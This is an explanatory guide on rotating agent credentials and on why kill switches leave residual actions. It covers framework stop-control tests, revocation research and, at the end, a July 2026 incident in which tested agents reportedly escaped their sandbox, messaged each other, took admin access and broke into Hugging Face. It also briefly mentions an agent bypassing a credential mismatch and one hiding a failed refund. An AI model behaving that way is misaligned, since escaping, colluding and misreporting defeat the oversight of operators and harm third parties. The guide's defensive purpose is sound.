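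Cloudflare worked from an incomplete inventory and left credentials in place because it believed nothing used them. That belief was a good reason to revoke them, since revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. Because the belief was wrong, some program would have stopped working, and its owner's complaint would have alerted Cloudflare to the Moveworks connection. That might have been a nuisance for a day or two, but it would have closed off the route the intruders used.

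Salesloft also missed part of the problem at first, saying that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

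Customers have fewer options when a supplier holds the tokens. They cannot see whether somebody has copied a token from the supplier's systems, so they depend on the supplier to tell them. Salesloft says it replaced customers' OAuth tokens and its own staff passwords while Drift was offline, which no customer could have done inside Salesloft's environment.

Customers can still limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. Cloudflare recommends giving outside applications only the access they need and restricting the internet addresses they can connect from. In the Drift attack, some logins came from Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and from servers at the hosting company DigitalOcean. A rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own addresses would probably have blocked them. If the online shop bought its support agent as a service, it could ask its email provider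 to restrict the agent's addresses in the same way, and it could give the agent access only to the support mailbox.

A credential can also remain valid after its owner stops using it, as Microsoft's key did. Microsoft no longer intended the 2016 key to sign new tokens, but it had never removed the key from the set that its services accepted. When Microsoft revoked the key in June 2023, it also had to clear stored data in other systems so that they would reject credentials made with the stolen key. Truffle Security's 398 working keys with a newer key alongside them look like the same failure on a smaller scale.

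An owner can check for this by trying the old credential after each rotation. The shop could use the old refund key to make a harmless request, such as asking the payment company for the account balance, and confirm that the company refuses it. If the request succeeds, the shop should try again an hour later, since some services take time to apply a deletion.

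## How can a credential be replaced while the agent is working?

The support agent may be halfway through a refund when its key is due for replacement. If the shop deactivates the old key before the harness has the new one, the payment company will refuse the refund. To avoid this, the shop keeps both keys active until every program has switched to the new one, then deactivates the old one.

### The steps of a rotation

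AWS and Google publish almost identical procedures for their customers. Ilac, a software manager at AWS, starts by creating a second key. Google Cloud adds an earlier step, in which the owner identifies the keys to replace. For the refund key, the steps are:

1. The shop creates a second key at the payment company and leaves the old one active.
2. It delivers the new key to the harness, the returns page and the finance team's reports.
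3. It confirms that all three use the new key and that nothing still uses the old one.
4. It disables the old key without deleting it.
5. It watches for refused calls and re-enables the old key if something breaks.
6. It deletes the old key.

Disabling comes first because deletion is final. AWS warns its customers that they cannot restore a deleted key. If the payment company offers only deletion, the shop cannot restore the old key after step 4, so it needs to be more certain of step 3.

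Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v3.0.0 L1*, an audit checklist for AWS accounts, suggests waiting several days and then checking whether anything has used the old key. The finance team's monthly report might not run during those days, so the check could miss it. The shop would find the report sooner by searching the last two months of logs for every program that has used the key. AWS recommends using its own logs and alarms to find these programs before the owner rotates or deactivates anything.

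An unfinished rotation can also delay the next one. According to Commvault's *Rotating AWS Secret Access Keys*, each AWS user can have at most two secret access keys. If an engineer created a second key last year and never deleted the first, then in an emergency someone must work out which one is safe to delete before creating a new one.

### How long the two credentials must overlap

The minimum overlap depends on how long a program can go on using the old credential after the new one is available:

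minimum overlap = cache lifetime + longest time a program uses a credential after reading it

Suppose the harness caches the refund key for 15 minutes and its longest task takes six hours. The shop puts the new key in its credential store at noon. If the harness refreshed its cache just before noon, it can keep giving new tasks the old key until almost 12:15. If each task reads the key only once, at the start, a task that begins just before 12:15 can use the old key until almost 18:15. Both keys must therefore work for at least 6 hours 15 minutes after the new one is stored.

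If the harness reads the key from its cache at every call, the last call with the old key goes out by 12:15, so 15 minutes is enough. The shop should add a few minutes for calls already in progress.

| When the harness reads the key | Longest task | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|
| At each call | Any length | 15 minutes |
| At the start of each task | 6 hours | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| At the start of each task | 6 hours of work, plus 64 hours waiting for approval over a weekend | 70 hours 15 minutes |
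| When the program starts | Any length | Until someone restarts the program |

A fixed waiting time can be too short. Commvault tells customers to wait two hours before deactivating the old key. If the shop waited two hours from noon, a task that picked up the old key at 12:15 would lose access at 14:00 with more than four hours of work left.

The case in the third row of the table is a particular problem with agents, because an agent that pauses for a manager's approval can hold a key for days. The shop could set a maximum task length, but reading the key at each call is better because then nobody has to estimate how long tasks last.

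During the overlap, a thief who has the old key can still use it. Six extra hours hardly matter on a 90-day schedule, but if the shop knows the key is stolen, it should skip the overlap and accept that some tasks will fail.

### Databases that allow one password per account

A database account usually has only one password, so the old and new passwords cannot both work at the same time. AWS's *Lambda function rotation strategies* describes two ways to handle this.

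The simpler strategy changes the account's password in the database and then updates the stored copy. Between the two steps, a program that fetches the stored password gets the old one, and the database may refuse it. AWS considers the risk low and advises programs to retry. Existing connections stay open, so a task that keeps its connection can continue. Caching causes longer failures because, as *Rotating the Database Password* points out, anything that holds the old password cannot open new connections until it fetches the password again. With a 15-minute cache, logins could fail for 15 minutes unless the harness fetches the password again whenever the database refuses it.

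The other strategy uses two accounts with the same permissions. Each rotation changes the password of the unused account and then switches programs to that account. The previous account keeps its password until the next rotation, so even long tasks have plenty of time to finish.

The drawback is that every password stays valid for two rotation intervals. Suppose the shop rotates every 90 days and a thief copies the current password at a random moment. It then stays valid for another 90 to 180 days, or 135 on average, compared with 45 under the simpler strategy. To bring the average back to 45 days, the shop would have to rotate every 30 days or disable the previous account once its tasks have finished.

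### Credentials that expire by themselves

The shop can create a separate database login for each task instead of sharing a long-lived password. When a task starts, the harness requests database access from a credential store. The store creates an account that expires after, say, seven hours, and it gives the password only to that task. The next task gets a different account and password.

tianpan.co's *Agent Credential Rotation*, a blog post, claims that this eliminates the rotation problem, since nobody needs to rotate a credential that expires on its own. But the store needs an administrator's credential to create the accounts, and that one does not expire unless somebody arranges it. It is also more powerful than any password the agent used to have. The shop still has to rotate it, although it now has one such credential in one place.

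Workload identities also expire. With SPIFFE, the harness asks a small service on the same machine for an identity, and the service checks facts from the operating system, such as which user account runs the program. If these match an entry that an administrator registered, the service issues the identity and renews it before it expires. Cloud platforms offer something similar. Ilac explains that programs on Amazon's own servers can use roles, whose temporary credentials expire and renew automatically, so the customer has no keys to rotate.

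Early renewal creates the overlap automatically. If the service renews a one-hour token after 30 minutes, the old token works for another 30. The overlap also determines how long the agent can keep working if the identity service fails. With the one-hour token, the agent always has at least 30 minutes of access left. With the five-minute tokens that Artis prefers, renewed halfway through, it might have only two and a half. Shorter-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them, but they also leave less time to repair the service.

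Workload identity works only where the receiving system accepts it. If the payment company issues only API keys, the harness can use its workload identity to open the shop's credential store, but the refund key stored there still needs ordinary rotation.

### Refresh tokens and parallel workers

An OAuth authorisation server can rotate the refresh token every time the harness uses it. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, and invalidates the old refresh token. It also records which tokens belong together, so it can detect theft. If a thief copies a refresh token and both the thief and the harness use it, whichever uses it second will present a token that the server has already invalidated.

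RFC 9700, the OAuth security guidance from the internet standards body IETF, explains that the server cannot tell the thief from the real owner, so it revokes the active refresh token. This stops the attack, but the real owner has to authorise the agent again.

Two workers that share a refresh token can set off the same response without any thief. Suppose the shop runs two copies of the support agent's harness, A and B, and both read the mailbox:

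- At 02:00, the shared access token expires. A sends refresh token 1 and receives a new access token and refresh token 2. The server invalidates refresh token 1.
- A second later, B sends refresh token 1, which it had read from the store before A replaced it. The server takes this for theft and revokes refresh token 2.
- B can no longer read the mailbox. A can continue until its access token expires at 03:00, unless the server has revoked that too.
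- At 03:00, A sends refresh token 2, and the server refuses it. Customers' emails go unanswered until someone authorises the agent again in the morning.

A single worker can lock itself out as well. If the server's reply gets lost on the network, the worker still has only refresh token 1, and retrying with it looks like theft. Some servers therefore accept a used token for a few more seconds, but a thief can also use it during that time.

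The shop can prevent the lockout by letting only one process renew tokens for all workers, or by authorising each worker separately. The IETF requires public clients to either rotate refresh tokens or use ones tied to a single client, for example through Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. Public clients are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a customer's laptop. A harness on the shop's server can usually authenticate itself, but many coding agents run on laptops.

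Detection also depends on the real agent still being in use. If the shop retires an agent without revoking its access, a thief with its last refresh token can keep renewing it, and nobody else will present the old one. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, but the thief's renewals count as activity.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. A client inside the harness sends tool calls to an MCP server, which might give access to the mailbox or the customer database. According to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP was current in September.

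The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that authorisation servers issue short-lived access tokens and requires them to rotate refresh tokens for public clients. An MCP server must not pass the client's token on to another service and must instead obtain a separate token for that service, so a token that leaks from the mailbox server should not give access to the customer database.

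The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires servers to answer an invalid or expired token with error code 401, while code 403 means the token lacks a permission. A harness can use these codes to tell whether it needs a new token or one with more permissions. It must not assume it will receive a refresh token, because the authorisation server decides whether to issue one. The Model Context Protocol proposal on refresh tokens warns that, without common guidance, some users would have to log in repeatedly and some clients would receive refresh tokens they cannot store safely.

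An agent may also need new permissions partway through a long task. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the client should request its earlier permissions again along with the new one. Otherwise the new token might let the agent issue a refund but not read the order. This keeps the task going, but the token accumulates permissions, so an agent that needed refund access for one step may keep it for the next five hours.

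The standard leaves much to the operator. Authorisation is optional, and servers that run on the same machine as the client read their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Changing such a credential usually means restarting the server, as in the last row of the overlap table. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the security company Tigera, adds that the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation or audit.

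An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization covers part of the gap for companies. According to rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), it was released in June 2026 and lets a company's login system grant access to every approved MCP server when an employee logs in. The company decides which servers its agents can reach, and employees no longer have to approve each connection.

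### When a service refuses the agent's call

tianpan.co puts the typical lifetime of an access token at one hour for Google, about eight hours for GitHub and twelve for Slack. A six-hour task that reads a Google mailbox would therefore need at least six tokens. When one expires, the harness should fetch a new one and repeat the call. This is safe after a 401 error, because the service has rejected the request without acting on it. It is less safe after a lost connection, since the payment company may already have paid the refund. Many payment companies let the caller attach a unique number to a request so that they pay only once if it arrives twice.

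If the second attempt also fails, the harness should stop the task and alert a person. Leaving the model to solve the problem is risky, since the PocketOS deletion began when an agent tried to get past a credential mismatch. A support agent could also hide the failure, for example by telling the customer that the refund is on its way.

An agent with an expired credential may look healthy from outside. According to tianpan.co, the process keeps running, but tickets stop appearing and messages stop going out. The blog gives no named case, but the mechanism is plausible because ordinary monitoring often checks only whether a program is running. The shop can also monitor the agent's output. If the agent normally issues 20 refunds a day and has issued none by mid-afternoon, someone should find out why.

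### Copies in prompts, logs and memory

Every rotation gives the harness a new secret that it might leak. *Agent credentials at scale* (Choubey, 2026) notes that a token in the application's memory can end up in logs, error reports or the model's input. AWS's *Lambda rotation functions* warns that the program that performs the rotation can also write secrets to its logs. If an agent saves notes between tasks, a key that appeared in the model's input may end up in those notes too.

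Completing the rotation makes copies of the old key useless, but it does not fix the leak. A day after delivering a new key, the shop could search its logs and the agent's notes for that key. If the key is there, the next one will probably end up there too.

A broker prevents most of these copies. Choubey's company, Composio, sells one. The harness sends only a reference to an account, such as "refunds", and the broker adds the real key to the outgoing call. When the shop changes the key, the reference stays the same, so nobody has to update or restart the agent, and the old key only has to work until calls already in progress finish. Choubey says that changing a key stored in a program's settings can instead take from many minutes to hours, because the team has to rebuild, test and restart the software.

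The user can also log in for the first time without exposing their password to the model. Arcade, another vendor, describes an MCP feature that pauses a tool call and opens a page in the user's browser where they can enter it.

However, a broker holds the keys to many services, so it is an attractive target, and all the agents that rely on it stop if it fails. It also does not make the requests themselves safer. If the support agent requests a refund because of a fraudulent email, the broker will attach the right key unless a separate rule blocks the payment.

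### Outages caused by rotation

The main objection to automated rotation is that a faulty program can disable a working credential everywhere at once. That happened to Microsoft on 15 March 2021. According to the company's preliminary explanation, reported in *Notification* (Turscak, 2021), an automated system regularly removed signing keys that Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for businesses, no longer used. Staff had marked one key "retain" because a complicated migration still needed it, but a bug made the system ignore the mark.

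The system removed the key from the public list at about 19:00 UTC. As applications downloaded the new list, they stopped trusting tokens signed with that key, so users could not log in to Teams, Office and other services. Microsoft restored the list at 21:05. But some storage services had cached the faulty list, and the last of them did not recover until 09:25 the next morning.

Manual rotation can also fail, as it did with Microsoft's consumer keys. Jones describes another case in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*. Engineers were replacing the credentials that R2, Cloudflare's file-storage service, used to reach its own storage systems. They omitted one setting from two commands, so the new credentials went to a test version of the service. Seventeen minutes after the test version began using them, the engineers deleted the old credentials, which the live service still needed.

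Because the deletion took time to spread, failures began only an hour later. For 67 minutes, every attempt to write a file failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read one. The engineers first suspected a delay in spreading the new credentials. They created another set but left out the same setting, so it also went to the test version. They found the mistake 58 minutes into the outage, and service returned nine minutes later when they sent the credentials to the right place.

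Cloudflare's engineers now rotate the credentials with an automated release tool that enforces the missing setting, and they may delete an old credential only after the storage logs show the new one in use. The log check would have caught the mistake during the 17 minutes. If the engineers had disabled the old credentials before deleting them, they could also have re-enabled them, although that change might have taken time to spread too.

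The shop can easily deliver a new key in stages by giving it to one of its ten workers, waiting an hour and then updating the rest. Removing the old key is harder to stage, since it affects every remaining user at once. In March 2021, Microsoft's new deployment safeguards covered adding a key but not yet removing one. The shop could disable the old refund key as a trial at a quiet time, look for refused calls and then re-enable it. The trial has to last longer than the service takes to apply the change; at Cloudflare, half an hour would have been too short to reveal the problem.

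Once the old key is permanently disabled, the organization should set an alert for any attempt to use it. An attempt may come from a forgotten program, an agent that kept the key in its notes, or a thief, and its source address will often show which.

Google Cloud advises against relying on expiry dates to rotate service-account keys, because a key that expires before its replacement is in place can cause an outage. A short-lived token can cause the same problem if it isn't renewed reliably.

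AWS's rotation program includes some of these safeguards. It stores the new secret as "pending", changes the password in the database, tests the new password and only then makes it the current version, keeping the last working version on record. But its standard test only reads data. An equivalent test of the refund key would pass even if the new key had no permission to issue refunds, so the shop should test it with a small refund to an account of its own.

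A failed rotation can also block later ones. If it leaves its "pending" label behind, AWS's system may treat the rotation as still in progress and return an error on each new attempt. The agent keeps working with the old password, so nobody notices unless the team has set an alert for failed rotations or for the password's age.

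## Why can an agent's work continue after the kill switch is used?

A kill switch may not stop actions that the agent has already started or handed to another program. Some of these can take effect after the switch reports that the agent has stopped, and those that do are called residual actions.

### One stop order

Suppose the support agent starts refunding customers who never complained. At 14:00 on a Friday, a manager presses the stop button. This ends the harness program, revokes the refund key and tells the email provider's authorisation server to issue no more tokens to the agent. At 14:01 the screen shows "stopped". Work can still survive in several places:

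- A tool call may be in progress. The harness sent one refund request just before the payment company disabled the key. The company had already accepted the request, so it pays the customer.
- A queued job may be waiting. The agent had put 40 refunds in a queue for a program that runs every night at 02:00 with its own key.
- A scheduled task may be due later. The agent had arranged for a mailing service to promise some customers a voucher on Monday morning.
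- A sub-agent may still be working. The fraud checker received a batch of claims at 13:50, and it runs in a different program from the support agent.
- A delegated credential may still be valid. The fraud checker has its own token for the order history, which the stop order did not mention.
- A self-contained token may not have expired. The mailbox token includes its expiry time and the authorisation server's signature. The mail service checks both without contacting the server, so it accepts the token until 14:40. If somebody started a second copy of the harness last week, that copy can go on reading the mailbox.

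The shop can ask the other systems to cancel what they have accepted, but cancellation is usually not guaranteed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives two examples. MCP's extension for long-running tasks treats cancellation as a status change that takes effect eventually. A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to each other, defines it as an attempt to cancel. Neither protocol can guarantee more, because the other system may already have done something it cannot undo. Even if that system acknowledges the cancellation request, the refund may still go through.

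### Adding up the time to stop

The time to stop runs from the decision to stop an agent to its last effect on any outside system. For one route from the agent to the outside world, the longest it can take is:

time to stop = propagation time + remaining token life + time to finish accepted work

Propagation time is how long the order takes to reach the systems that issue or check the agent's credentials. It can be longer than operators expect, as with the deleted Google API keys that kept working for up to 23 minutes. Remaining token life is how long services keep accepting the last token the agent received before the order arrived. The third term covers anything a service accepted before that token expired.

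The table applies the sum to four of the support agent's routes, assuming that the order takes one minute to arrive.

| Route | Propagation | Remaining token life | Accepted work | Longest time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds with the API key | 1 minute | None, as the shop revokes the key | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Mailbox with a one-hour self-contained token | 1 minute | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 62 minutes |
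| Order history, through the fraud checker's six-hour token | 1 minute | 6 hours | 5 minutes | 6 hours 6 minutes |
| Refunds in the nightly queue | 1 minute | None, as the nightly program has its own key | Up to 24 hours | 24 hours 1 minute |

The agent has fully stopped only when its slowest route has. Here that takes just over 24 hours, and shortening the mailbox token's lifetime to five minutes would not reduce it. The shop would gain far more by having the nightly program check that the agent still has permission before it issues each refund the agent requested. The fraud checker's route would then be the slowest, but that matters less because the fraud checker only reads orders.

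These figures are upper limits. If the harness renews its one-hour mailbox token only when the old one expires, the token will have 30 minutes left on average when the agent is stopped at a random moment. Renewing earlier, for example after 30 minutes, lets the agent keep working through a short outage of the identity service, but it also makes the agent slower to stop, because the newest token always has between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average.

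The token's remaining lifetime no longer matters if the operator ends every program that has a copy of the token. This is a good reason to stop the harness as well as revoke the credentials, but it works only if the operator knows about every copy.

### Shortening the token's remaining life

One remedy is token introspection. Each time the agent presents a token, the receiving service checks with the authorisation server whether the token is still active, and refuses the call if it is not. To limit traffic, the service can reuse each result for a short time, such as one minute. In the mailbox route, that minute replaces the 60 minutes of remaining token life, and the longest time to stop falls from 62 minutes to three.

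Introspection depends on a central server, as OpenAI's Control Room does. When that server fails, a service must either refuse every call, which stops healthy agents too, or accept tokens unchecked, which disables the kill switch until the server recovers. The shop can choose introspection for its own database, but only the email provider can decide how its mail service checks tokens.

With shared security signals, the login system notifies each connected service when it withdraws someone's access, so the services don't have to keep checking. The delay can be as short as the time it takes to deliver one message. But if a message gets lost, the service may keep accepting the token until it expires, so operators still need short token lifetimes as a fallback.

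*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool or an outside login system to request that an authorisation server revoke all of a user's tokens and issue no new ones until the user logs in again. This would suit an agent that borrows a person's account, since the person can log in again and the agent, without the password, cannot. It is less clear how the proposal would apply to an agent with its own identity. The proposal is an early draft, and the request goes only to the authorisation server, so a service that checks self-contained tokens by itself would still need to be notified separately.

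A lease is a permission that expires unless it is renewed. Suppose the shop's tool gateway accepts the agent's calls only while the agent has a 60-second lease, which a control program renews every 20 seconds. To stop the agent, the shop stops renewing the lease. It then expires within 60 seconds, even if a network failure keeps stop orders from reaching the gateway. By contrast, introspection and signals both need a working connection at the moment of the stop.

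However, a lease also stops the agent whenever the control program fails for more than a minute. It also depends on accurate clocks. Zhu and Wang would count an expired lease as evidence that the agent stopped only if the time source is trustworthy and the operator has allowed for differences between clocks. They also require an account of any work derived from the lease. None of these methods recalls a refund that is already in the nightly queue.

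### Okta's kill switch

Okta, the staff-login company, sells a product called Okta for AI Agents. Okta advertises its kill switch as a way to "instantly revoke rogue agents". The company's support page describes something slower. According to Okta, the switch is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables three things:

1. the agent's record in Okta
2. the application linked to the agent
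3. the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens

The agent can obtain new tokens until all three are off. Tokens it already has remain valid until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them.

Suppose a manager decides at 14:00 to stop an agent whose tokens last an hour, and an administrator blocks new tokens at 14:05. A token issued at 14:04 still works until 15:04. An administrator who assumes the block stops the agent instantly may skip the extra step that would have ended its access sooner.

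Explicitly revoking a token may not stop its use either. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* requires authorisation servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Even if the server supports both, a service that checks self-contained tokens without contacting the server will accept a revoked token until it expires. Before relying on any product's kill switch, a customer should revoke a test token and then try it on each connected service.

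The three steps are easy to confuse. Okta notes in its help pages that deactivating an agent does not affect its credentials or linked apps. Deleting the agent removes it from Okta but not from the outside application that provides it. An administrator cannot deactivate an agent's only public key. The third step, disabling an authorisation server, would also stop any other agents that share it from getting new tokens.

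Okta's kill switch has no automatic trigger. Okta's undated support page says that automatic triggers are planned and that customers who need a fast response should set up monitoring alerts and a written manual procedure. In an April datasheet, Okta (2026) likewise says that security teams can "manually deactivate" a rogue agent. With a manual switch, a false alarm does not stop a working agent, but if a real alert arrives at 03:00, the agent keeps running until someone is awake to stop it. Okta does document an API for deactivating an agent's record, so a customer's own monitoring software could carry out at least the first step.

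### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Many developers build their harness with an agent framework, a software library that supplies ready-made parts for running the loop, pausing for approval and cancelling a run. Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The paper, *Stop Means Stop*, is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher.

The main tests need no AI model. Khan wrote small workflows from ordinary program functions, and each "action" simply added a line to a log, so he could see exactly when it happened and how often. He decided in advance what would count as a failure. The tests checked four guarantees that an operator might reasonably expect:

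- While the run waits for a person's decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When the run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the framework has reported that a run is cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework kept all the guarantees that applied to it.

| Framework | Approval and rejection | No repeats after resuming | Cancellation | Timeout |
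|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Failed | Failed | Failed for some tools | Failed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Failed | Passed | Failed for some tools | Passed |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Failed | Passed | Failed for some tools | Failed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Failed | Passed | Failed for some tools | Passed |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Failed for some tools | Reported the timeout only after the action had finished |
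| LangGraph.js | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In all five Python frameworks tested, cancelling a run did not stop a tool that was running on a separate thread, which runs alongside the program's main loop. The framework reported the cancellation, and the tool's action took effect afterwards. In LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK, a tool written in a style that Python can interrupt did stop. The same cancel button can therefore stop one tool but not another, and the operator can't tell from the button which will happen.

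Two of the timeout failures are less serious than they look. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no timeout for a whole run, so Khan added a deadline from outside. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids one version of the problem because it does not allow a timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt, so developers discover the limitation while building the agent rather than during an emergency.

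Khan ran the same checks on Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. Temporal delivers a cancellation only when a task reports that it is still running. A task that sent regular reports stopped cleanly, but a task that sent none went on to complete its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so developers can plan for it.

In the approval failures, one action waited for a decision while another from the same step went ahead, and a later rejection could not undo it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead this way, while the pause held all 694 that came later or depended on the approval. The pause stops most of the work, which may be why developers don't notice the actions it misses.

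### How often the failures happen

Khan also ran four real models with LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the approval failure. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during an approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. The DeepSeek model had none because it always requested its actions one at a time.

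These runs tested approval pauses and never cancelled anything, so the 18% figure is not a failure rate for kill switches. The tasks were also not typical. In customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, Khan found 71 turns in which a model requested an action that would need approval. The model never requested a harmless lookup at the same time, which was the combination he had measured on his own tasks. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 turns, and Claude never did.

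Khan concludes that the fault is severe but mostly latent, because it appears only when a model requests several actions at once. That seems right for the models he tested. Newer models may do this more often, so an operator who switches models could expose the fault without changing the framework.

Besides running his own tests, Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 incidents reported by users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work after a resume, five involved several approval requests at once, and two involved cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user cancelled it.

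None of the 13 reports describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding about it. Khan suggests that users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool. He treats the 13 as a minimum count, not a rate, which is sensible because nobody knows how many runs had no trouble.

### A gate that every action must pass

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that sits between the agent's tools and the outside world. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it sends the gate a request. The gate holds actions that need approval and rejects any that have already happened. Once an operator cancels a run, the gate rejects all further requests from that run, even one that a forgotten thread sends an hour later. The thread may keep running if the framework fails to stop it, but it can no longer issue a refund.

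When Khan sent the actions from his 1,200 live runs through the gate, none took effect during a pause. In 20 benchmark tasks, the gate allowed all 20 legitimate changes, typically delaying each by about a millisecond. These results show that the design can work, but Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer adds a parcel-carrier tool to the support agent and forgets the extra code, the gate cannot stop that tool. Khan proposes having the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails the first time somebody uses it, and the developer finds the omission. Tools that act by writing to shared files need further restrictions.

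The gate also cannot stop an action it has already allowed, so the sum still includes the time to finish accepted work. Cancelling a run may leave work half-finished. For example, if the gate allows a hold on a customer's card and the operator cancels the run before the charge, the hold stays until somebody releases it. The gate cancels by run, so a sub-agent with a different run identifier would have to be cancelled separately. If the gate breaks down, tools must treat a missing response as a refusal, which stops all the agents that use the gate.

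### Why three confirmations do not prove a stop

The gate covers only one operator's own tools. In a September 2026 preprint, Zhu and Wang consider work that has spread across several companies' systems. Their main example is a remote worker program supported by two separate authorisations, A and B. In the shop, A might belong to customer support and B to finance.

Before the shop stops the support agent, work under A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The shop then correctly confirms that the task is cancelled, the agent's token is revoked and the agent's process has ended. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the shared worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into an order.

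| Confirmation | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's status is "cancelled" | The other system accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way, or passed on to others, takes effect |
| The token is revoked | Its issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it still work, and so do jobs accepted earlier |
| The process has ended | One program on one machine has stopped | Remote tasks, queues and schedules continue |

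Combining the three does not help, because none of them covers the message in the queue. Shutting down the shared worker would help, but it would also stop finance's work. If the shop leaves the worker running, support's cancelled work may continue under finance's authorisation. Zhu and Wang would let a job continue only if the worker explicitly switches it to authorisation B and B is sufficient by itself. The job must also stay exactly the same, so that nobody can use the change of authorisation to widen it.

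Their procedure for the rest begins by retiring authorisation A, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each service then sets up a barrier, refusing anything that arrives later under A and providing a receipt for everything it accepted earlier. Finally, the operator matches every message one system sent with a record of what happened to it at the other end. Without this step, a message could still be travelling between two systems when the sender correctly reports that it has nothing left to send and the receiver correctly reports that it has nothing waiting.

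The procedure ends in one of three verdicts:

- "Quiescent" means that every service has accounted for its earlier work and refuses anything new under the retired authorisation.
- "Not quiescent" means that the operator knows of something still open, such as the message in the queue.
- "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting longer does not turn either of the last two into the first. A service that provides no list of pending work, no barrier and no receipts always leads to "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing two cases that differ only in whether such a service has a delayed job waiting. Everything the operator can see is the same in both, so any rule that declares a stop when no job is waiting will wrongly declare one when a job is.

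Even "quiescent" is a limited claim. It does not mean that anyone has reversed the earlier refunds, or that the shared worker is idle.

Zhu and Wang's test suite has only 17 cases, all run on a local machine with no real outside services and with harmless records in place of payments. All 17 came out as the authors expected. The most useful cases compare the same late action under different controls. The action went through in both cases that used only cancellation, and again when the test retired the authorisation without a barrier. The receiving end refused the action in both cases where the test retired the authorisation and used a barrier. This supports the argument for checking permission where the action takes effect, but it doesn't show that real payment companies or email providers could supply the barriers and receipts.

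Few outside services are likely to build them for one small shop, but the shop can still use the three verdicts. At 14:01 that Friday, its screen could show that the refund key no longer works, that 40 refunds are still in the nightly queue and that the fraud checker's state is unknown. The manager would then have almost twelve hours to empty the queue.

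## What did OpenAI's July 2026 incident show about revoking credentials under pressure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already found the agents misusing its internal systems and revoked their credentials on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet just over two days later.

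The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, then entered Hugging Face using leaked credentials and flaws in its dataset processing. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

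OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it gives customers. It later found that ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. The online shop's support agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. But once the agents had the credentials, the owners of those credentials faced the same problem as they would with a human thief.

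| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents leave each other messages on Artifactory and use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers the administrator access, takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
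| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests, and agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test and revoking more credentials. |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace credentials it has found, and learns that Hugging Face has already replaced two of them. |

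Some published dates differ. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk by OpenAI, dates the first revocation to 4 July and OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July. OpenAI's later technical report gives 5 July and 17 July. The table uses the report's dates, except for the start of the wider revocation on 19 July, which comes from Willison.

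### Why the first revocation did not last

OpenAI had given many research jobs the same Artifactory credential. On 26 June, agents used it and a flaw in the server to get an administrator token, then created two administrator accounts. Revoking the shared credential alone would have left those accounts in place.

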